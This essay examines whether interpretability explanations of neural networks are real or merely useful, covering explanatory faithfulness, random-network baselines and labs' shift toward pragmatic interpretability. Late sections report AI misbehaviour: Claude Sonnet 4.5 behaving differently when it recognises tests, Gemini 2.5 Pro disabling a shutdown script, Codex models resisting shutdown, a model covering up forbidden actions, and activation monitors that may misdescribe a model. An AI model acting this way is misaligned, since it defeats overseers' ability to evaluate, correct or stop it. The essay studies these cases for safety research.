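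In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a more ambitious realism. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. The ideal version, which they call an ur-explanation, accounts for a network's behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the internal structures the network has learned. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, so matching its outputs isn't enough.

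One example of a faithful explanation comes from 2023 research by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, here with 113 hours. The network represents each number as angles around circles, combines the two numbers' angles using the trigonometric rules for sums, and favours the answer whose angles best match those of the sum. The higher-level variables are the angles of the sum.

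Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Putnam's no-miracles argument twice to support their view. First, networks make accurate predictions about new data, which would be a miracle if their internal representations did not at least roughly correspond to things in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, including under interventions, that success would be a miracle unless the explanation resembled the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should be realists about features and that the ur-explanation is unique.

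Van Fraassen's reply to the original argument partly applies here. Training changes weights that predict badly, so we should expect the surviving weights to fit the training data. But this doesn't explain why they also work on new data, so the reply only weakens the first step.

The claim of uniqueness is harder to defend. Success in prediction can't single out one explanation when others predict equally well, as in the tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied. A complete list of the activations also matches every layer perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this trivial explanation is always available but say it is usually poor because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They also say that the best explanation depends on which concepts its readers already have and what they want to do with it. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only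 "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision.

Realists about higher-level variables could answer that one structure can have many good descriptions, as one city can have many good maps. That is consistent, but then they are realists about whatever those descriptions all describe. The obvious candidate is the computational graph, whose reality nobody disputed.

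It is also hard to say what would falsify the hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi already accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", so one such network would not refute it. Failing to find an explanation would not refute it either, since the search may be too hard. If a network used concepts that no human could grasp, an explanation could still exist, though the case would count against their separate conjecture that people can understand whatever matters to a network's behaviour.

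A fairer test would compare two networks with the same architecture, one trained on real labels and the other on random labels. Freeborn describes experiments in which the same kind of network fitted random labels perfectly and generalised well when trained on real ones. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can only memorise them. If the hypothesis is right, networks trained on real labels should have much shorter faithful explanations than networks trained on random ones. No such difference across many tasks would be strong evidence against it. The uniqueness claim would fail separately if two explanations at the same level of precision matched every layer under every intervention but described different algorithms.

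### Several real descriptions at once

Pluralists count more than one coarse-graining of a network as real. This view is easy to accept when the descriptions differ only in detail or concern different effects, as with the logic gates and the instructions of the 6502 chip. Pluralism doesn't imply that all proposals are equally good. Williams and colleagues favour it, but still leave it to research to determine when models represent things along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

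Suppose one researcher says that a language model's verb agrees with the subject, and another says that it agrees with the nearest noun. Both would expect "are" after "The keys". After "The keys to the cabinet", the first would expect "are" and the second "is", so they can't both be right about that sentence. But the model might follow the subject in short sentences and the nearest noun in long ones, in which case each claim would be true of some inputs but not all. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that networks capture real patterns, but their competence often consists of locally reliable fragments like these rather than a few general principles.

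Scientists sometimes use models that contradict each other. Nefdt and Ladyman mention climate science, where different models serve different purposes, and suggest that grammars and language models might be related in the same way. On their view, a good model captures modal structure, which concerns what could or would happen as well as what does. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt apply this standard to language models and argue that they are good scientific models of certain aspects of human language. A model can capture modal structure incompletely, so two models that conflict somewhere may each be right about a different part of it.

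Thermodynamics is the standard example of a successful higher-level theory, but critics of realism argue that even it depends on an observer's choices. Boltzmann's entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the large-scale state of a gas. In classical physics, positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite count, a physicist has to divide the possibilities into cells, and classical physics doesn't specify how large a cell should be. Gibbs's entropy, defined without cells, stays constant as an isolated gas evolves, so the familiar increase appears only after coarse-graining, which groups the arrangements into cells.

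The size of the cells matters little. Halving every cell doubles the count for each large-scale state, which adds k ln 2 (where k is Boltzmann's constant) to every entropy and leaves the differences between states unchanged. The choice of large-scale variables matters more. The physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that chemists cannot yet tell apart. If equal amounts at the same temperature and pressure mix, these chemists will calculate no change in entropy. Later chemists who have discovered a substance that dissolves only one kind will calculate an increase of Nk ln 2, where N is the total number of atoms. Neither group has made a mistake, because only the later chemists can get useful work out of the mixing. Entropy depends on what people can measure and control, but once that is specified, its value isn't a matter of opinion.

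### Degrees and conditions

The accounts differ in whether reality comes in degrees and in what it depends on besides the network.

| Account | Is reality a matter of degree? | What else does it depend on? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's real patterns | Yes, since descriptions can be more or less short and accurate | The data, and therefore the inputs |
| Ladyman and Ross's version | Less so, since a pattern either is redundant or is not | Which further cases the pattern has to predict |
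| Millière's algorithms | In practice, since a match can be partial | The permitted interventions, inputs and maps |
| Robustness | Yes, since methods can be more or less numerous and independent | The methods and the standard of sameness |
| Entity realism | No, as Hacking put it | The interventions that people can carry out |
| Explanatory View | Faithfulness is, but the existence of an ur-explanation is not | The range of inputs |

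Something can be relative to inputs or interventions without being up to the observer. A train can be at rest relative to its passengers and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, and both are facts about the train. Similarly, it is a fact about a network that a variable predicts its output on some inputs and fails on others.

A realist who accepts this can still say that a variable is real for a given set of inputs and interventions, whether or not anyone finds it useful. To call it real without qualification, they would need a reason to treat one set as the correct one for that network. The training data are the most plausible choice because they shaped the weights. But different data could have produced the same weights, and many interventions produce activations that no training example did.

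## Is usefulness for prediction and control enough?

An instrumentalist can agree that a variable predicts a network's output on some inputs and fails on others, and still see no point in calling it real. On this view, researchers only need the description that best answers their question, and higher-level variables only have to make the network easier to predict and control. The position is stronger here than in physics because researchers have full access to the network. Someone who doesn't believe in higher-level variables can still account for every output with the computational graph, whereas a physicist who doesn't believe in electrons has nothing to replace them with.

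### Explanations as estimates

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give this view a statistical form. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal workings. They describe it as a kind of scientific realism, because it aims to discover the one true algorithm behind the behaviour. They prefer to treat explanations as useful models for prediction, manipulation and control. They argue that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right kind of description depends on its purpose.

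Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test, about 50 will pass.

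Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also had some success predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on.

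These two results probably have different causes. Testing many directions produces some correlations by luck, as happened with the salmon, but luck is a poor explanation for a probe that works on new sentences. More likely, as with the autoencoders that found features in random networks, enough of the text's structure survives in the activations for the probe to learn which words are common in bad reviews.

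The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a parameter, an unknown quantity that researchers estimate from data, as they might estimate the average height of a population. The data are computational traces, which are records of activations and outputs from ordinary runs or from interventions. A researcher first has to specify which questions about the network matter and how much, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. Each explanation *e* then has an expected error:

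L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation has the lowest L, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation does.

Suppose we allow two explanations of the earlier unit y = ReLU(h1 + h2), one that predicts y from the sum of h1 and h2 and one that predicts it from their product. The task is to predict y when a researcher sets (h1, h2) to (2, 3), (4, 1) and (−1, 6). Both explanations can give the correct answer, which is 5 each time, so the task isn't identifiable. It becomes identifiable if the researcher adds (1, 6), where y is 7. The product is 6 for both (2, 3) and (1, 6), so an explanation based on it must give the same answer for both, and its average error over the four questions is at least 0.5. The explanation based on the sum still has no error.

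In practice, researchers can test only some of the questions, on some inputs. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues therefore want them to report a range of plausible explanations, as clinical trials do for the size of an effect. If two explanations answer every chosen question equally well, more data of the same kind won't narrow that range.

### A comparison with random networks

The simplest safeguard is to apply the same method to networks with the same architecture and random weights. If B is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained one, the test gives

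p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A low p means that networks with random weights rarely do as well as the trained one. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues used 20 random networks in each of three experiments with probes, so p could not be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network matched the trained one, p rose to about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In the first experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's trained layers. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than the random networks. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and only the middle layers passed the test. In the third, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the numbers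 that represent each token before the first layer, because these already contain some geographic information. The trained model's final layers still did better than the random networks.

The sentiment result shows that the probe's accuracy was poor evidence that BERT has a variable for sentiment. BERT may still have one, because a test with 20 random networks can miss a real difference. Someone who only wants to sort film reviews needn't care, since a probe on a random network might sort them well enough. The comparison with random networks matters to people who want to know what training did to BERT, including instrumentalists who want to predict its behaviour.

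Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues themselves call the test "a very low bar". Two incompatible explanations could both score far better on a trained network than on any random one, so the test doesn't solve the problem of identifiability.

A realist could accept nearly all of this proposal. The paper's pragmatism mostly concerns the researcher's role in choosing the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error. Once these are fixed, the paper treats the best explanation as objective, "a property of the system itself and the interpretability task". That is close to the realist view that a variable is real relative to a set of inputs and interventions.

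### Choosing variables before testing them

Somebody also has to decide which variables an explanation may contain. We can't use the methods of causal inference to decide this, because they start from variables that are already well defined. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán illustrated this in 2016 with obesity. The question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until we say how someone's weight would change and over what period. Losing weight through exercise and losing it through illness are different interventions, and we can't work out from a formula which one the question is about.

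The same difficulty arises when a researcher says that an attention head makes a language model truthful. "Truthful" could mean only that the model avoids false statements, or also that it volunteers relevant facts, and the head might affect one but not the other. Researchers who study a model's written reasoning likewise disagree about whether its basic unit is a token, a sentence or a whole step of the argument.

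Some interpretability researchers conclude that every causal variable is a subjective choice, and that formal methods only move the choice elsewhere. An algorithm that discovers variables without labels still depends on the data someone gave it and on a rule for what counts as a good variable, such as statistical independence. Limiting alignment maps to linear ones is also a choice, which people defend by checking the results in cases where they think they know the answer.

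The proposed remedy is to make the choices public and easy to check. A researcher defines the variable in ordinary language, such as "answers the user's request", and has a language model judge whether each text fits the definition. People then check perhaps a hundred of these judgements by hand. The researcher publishes the definition and the labelling procedure along with the code, so others can dispute or refine them. The approach follows the example of John Snow's 1854 cholera study, which depended on going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water.

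This is good advice, particularly for variables such as helpfulness that people define by their meaning. But agreement among human judges shows only that a definition is clear, not that the network uses anything corresponding to it. A language model that applies the definition consistently may also be making the same mistake each time.

Calling the variables subjective also confuses the choice of which variables to test, which people make, with the results, which they don't choose. In the equality experiments, distributed alignment search failed to find an algorithm that stored the first object, and seeing that failure required no human judgement about what "first object" means. The argument does succeed against realists who hope that a formal method will supply the variables without any prior choice.

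### Computation without metaphysics

Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, argues that philosophers can account for why computational explanations of the brain work without first saying what a computer is. Philosophers usually assume that these explanations work because the brain is a computer, which is why they start with that question. Traffic engineers model jams with the equations of fluids without assuming that traffic is a fluid. Hospital teams have improved how they hand over patients after surgery by copying Formula 1 pit crews, and we can see why that helps without a theory of racing cars.

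On Richmond's account, neuroscientists borrow from computing in the same way, taking languages for describing causal structure, such as wiring diagrams and algorithms, and concepts for asking questions about it, such as efficiency and levels of abstraction. Engineers ignore everything about a wire except whether it carries a 1 or a 0, because that distinction lets them build logic gates. Neuroscientists can simplify neurons for similar reasons.

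Putnam's rock is therefore not a counterexample, because Richmond offers no definition of a computer for it to satisfy. But some mapping connects the rock to a model of addition, so one could still ask why the model doesn't describe the rock. Richmond answers that scientists don't accept just any mapping, because what they already know about the brain limits which of its parts could correspond to the terms of a model. If synaptic weights turned out to play little part in memory, for example, a model that matched those weights to stored memories would be wrong.

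This instrumentalism is weaker than it may seem, because Richmond does without facts about what really is a computer but still assumes that the brain has causal structures and that good models capture them. The argument is also about brains. For artificial networks, everyone agrees that the network's graph is a computation, and the open question is which higher-level algorithm, if any, it implements. Geiger and colleagues think that question needs a general account of implementation, whereas a follower of Richmond would ask only whether describing the network by an algorithm helps. But Richmond's answer about the rock uses background knowledge to exclude bad mappings, and researchers still disagree about which mappings to exclude for trained networks.

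Richmond, in *Computational Externalism*, adds that a brain has its computational structure only in relation to its environment. In the paper's main example, colour vision, the environment determines which parts of the brain's causal structure count as computation. If the same holds for artificial networks, two copies with identical weights could have different computational structures in different environments.

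### What the laboratories have decided

Two leading interpretability teams have recently moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up on complete reverse-engineering. The team now measures progress by proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems expected with future ones. Examples include extracting a goal that other researchers have trained into a model and finding a small change to a prompt that stops the model from deceiving people.

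The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mostly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but came to think it had learned little from this measure. For instance, the team had predicted that probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

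Work at Anthropic illustrates the team's view. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had no detailed account of the mechanism, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the direction from the prompt pair.

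Google DeepMind mentions another explanation, which it thinks is unlikely. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Successful steering doesn't show which explanation is right. An instrumentalist has as much reason as a realist to find out, because the two explanations predict different behaviour from the unaltered model when it takes a situation to be real.

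*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new work on models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is that investigators need to explain incidents such as a model's attempt to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do.

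Both statements set priorities that a realist could accept if they thought complete understanding was possible but too slow to reach, so neither is an argument for instrumentalism. Google DeepMind says that networks seem to have "some legible structure" that shows the main factors behind their behaviour, alongside many messy rules of thumb, though it adds that its change of direction doesn't depend on this. Its team treats success on a task as evidence that an insight is true, but doesn't equate truth with success. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which sounds like a question about internal facts, but offers no theory of what those facts are.

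Research priorities can still have some of the effects of a philosophical position. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that research on a model's internals now has to beat methods that need fewer resources and look only at the model's behaviour. Research then survives if it passes that test, whether or not it produced any understanding.

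### The realist's appeal to success

Realists can reply that success on new cases needs explaining. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency in Llama's prompts, causal variables still predicted when the model would answer correctly. They can argue that this would be a strange coincidence if the variables were only convenient fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply this no-miracles argument to networks.

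In physics the argument depends on there being no other explanation for predictive success, but in a network the graph already provides one. Suppose a researcher notices in a hundred trials that the sum h1 + h2 predicts y = ReLU(h1 + h2), then tries the new pair (7, −3) and correctly predicts 4. The prediction succeeded because the graph adds 7 to −3 and ReLU leaves a positive total unchanged. This explanation uses only two activations and two operations, so no further entity is needed to account for the success.

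The realist still has a reply, because running the graph explains only one success at a time. Explaining why a single short rule works for every pair requires the general fact that y depends on h1 and h2 only through their sum. That fact was true before anyone noticed it. But it follows from the graph by simple algebra, so an instrumentalist can accept it and still see no gain in calling the sum real. In this example, the two sides disagree about little more than whether to use the word "real".

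For most variables in large networks, nobody has derived such a fact. Reliable success on new inputs is good evidence that one exists, but that fact may not be the one the researcher has in mind. For example, the false match between a review's topic and its sentiment also worked on new reviews.

### Variables that serve many tasks

A second reply starts from the instrumentalist's own standard of usefulness. Usefulness is relative to a task, but some variables are useful for many tasks. For example, whether a subject is singular matters for choosing between "is" and "are", and also between "it" and "they" in the next sentence. If one internal variable governed both choices, its usefulness would hardly depend on a particular researcher's goals.

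A realist could avoid relying on researchers' tasks by counting the later units that depend on a variable. Suppose a layer has two activations, h1 and h2, that feed ten units. Nine depend only on h1 + h2, and the tenth depends on h1 − h2. The sum is enough to predict nine of the ten units, which is a fact about the graph. But predicting all ten takes as much detail as the original activations, as in the earlier example with three units. To prefer the sum, someone has to decide that keeping one number instead of two matters more than predicting the tenth unit. That might be a poor choice if the tenth unit made a model refuse dangerous requests.

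Google DeepMind's experience also gives limited support to the idea that researchers have already found such general-purpose variables. The team found that when it knew what it wanted to study, building a data set for that purpose worked better than using sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to supply features for any task. This counts against sparse autoencoders as a method of finding general variables more than it counts against the existence of those variables.

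### What an estimate estimates

A further objection to the statistical proposal is that we can estimate a quantity only if it exists, so a researcher who treats explanations as parameters seems to have admitted that the true explanation exists.

An estimate can have a definite target even when the model behind it is false, so the objection proves less than it appears to. Suppose someone fits a straight line to the curve y = x², using the points where x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The line with the smallest squared error has a slope of 3. The four points and the chosen measure of error determine that slope, so anyone who gets a different one has made a mistake, even though no part of the curve is straight. Similarly, an algorithm can be the best of those allowed without being what the network does.

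The example also suggests how a realist could do better. If we add the points where x is 4 and 5, the best slope rises to 5. If the data lay on a line, the slope would have stayed the same. Researchers could estimate the best explanation of a network several times in the same way, with different inputs and interventions. If the same explanation remains the best and its errors stay small, we have more reason to think it describes the network than if it were the best only under the original conditions. But an instrumentalist would also value this stability, because it makes an explanation safer to rely on. Somebody must also still decide how widely to vary the conditions.

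### When the two views recommend different research

Both sides want predictions that hold up, so they would often run the same experiments. Their advice differs most when a method works and nobody knows why.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to trace factual knowledge in language models to particular layers, and developed a way to change a fact by editing the weights there. Peter Hase and colleagues found a year later that the tracing didn't predict which layers were best to edit. In 2025, Wang and Veitch showed that edits in random places could work as well as edits in the supposed location. Someone who only wants to change facts doesn't need to know where the model stores them. A realist would conclude that successful editing was never good evidence of where a fact is stored, and would look for a better test.

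Researchers also have to decide whether to look inside a model at all. Google DeepMind studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through mathematics problems, disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they ended the investigation. An instrumentalist would consider this sensible, but a realist would have wanted to know whether the written reasoning matched the process that produced the behaviour. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion about instructions may not explain the behaviour in every model.

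The two views also differ on how much effort to put into complete explanations. thezvi quotes Cammarata's conclusion that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks". Anyone who agrees has a reason to keep cataloguing neurons before having a use for the catalogue. An instrumentalist would first want to see a task on which the catalogue beats a probe or a well-chosen prompt.

The stakes may be highest in monitoring. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, one that turns an activation into a written description and another that rebuilds the activation from the description. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the first model may describe thoughts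 the monitored network never had.

An instrumentalist would check how often the descriptions warn of bad behaviour and how often they raise false alarms, and would consider the monitor ready to use if both rates were good enough. A realist would also change the activations in ways that ought to change the description, then see whether the network's behaviour changed to match. These experiments might not improve the monitor's score on past incidents, but they would be worth doing if the monitor had to deal with a new kind of misbehaviour, for which there is no record of false alarms and missed warnings.
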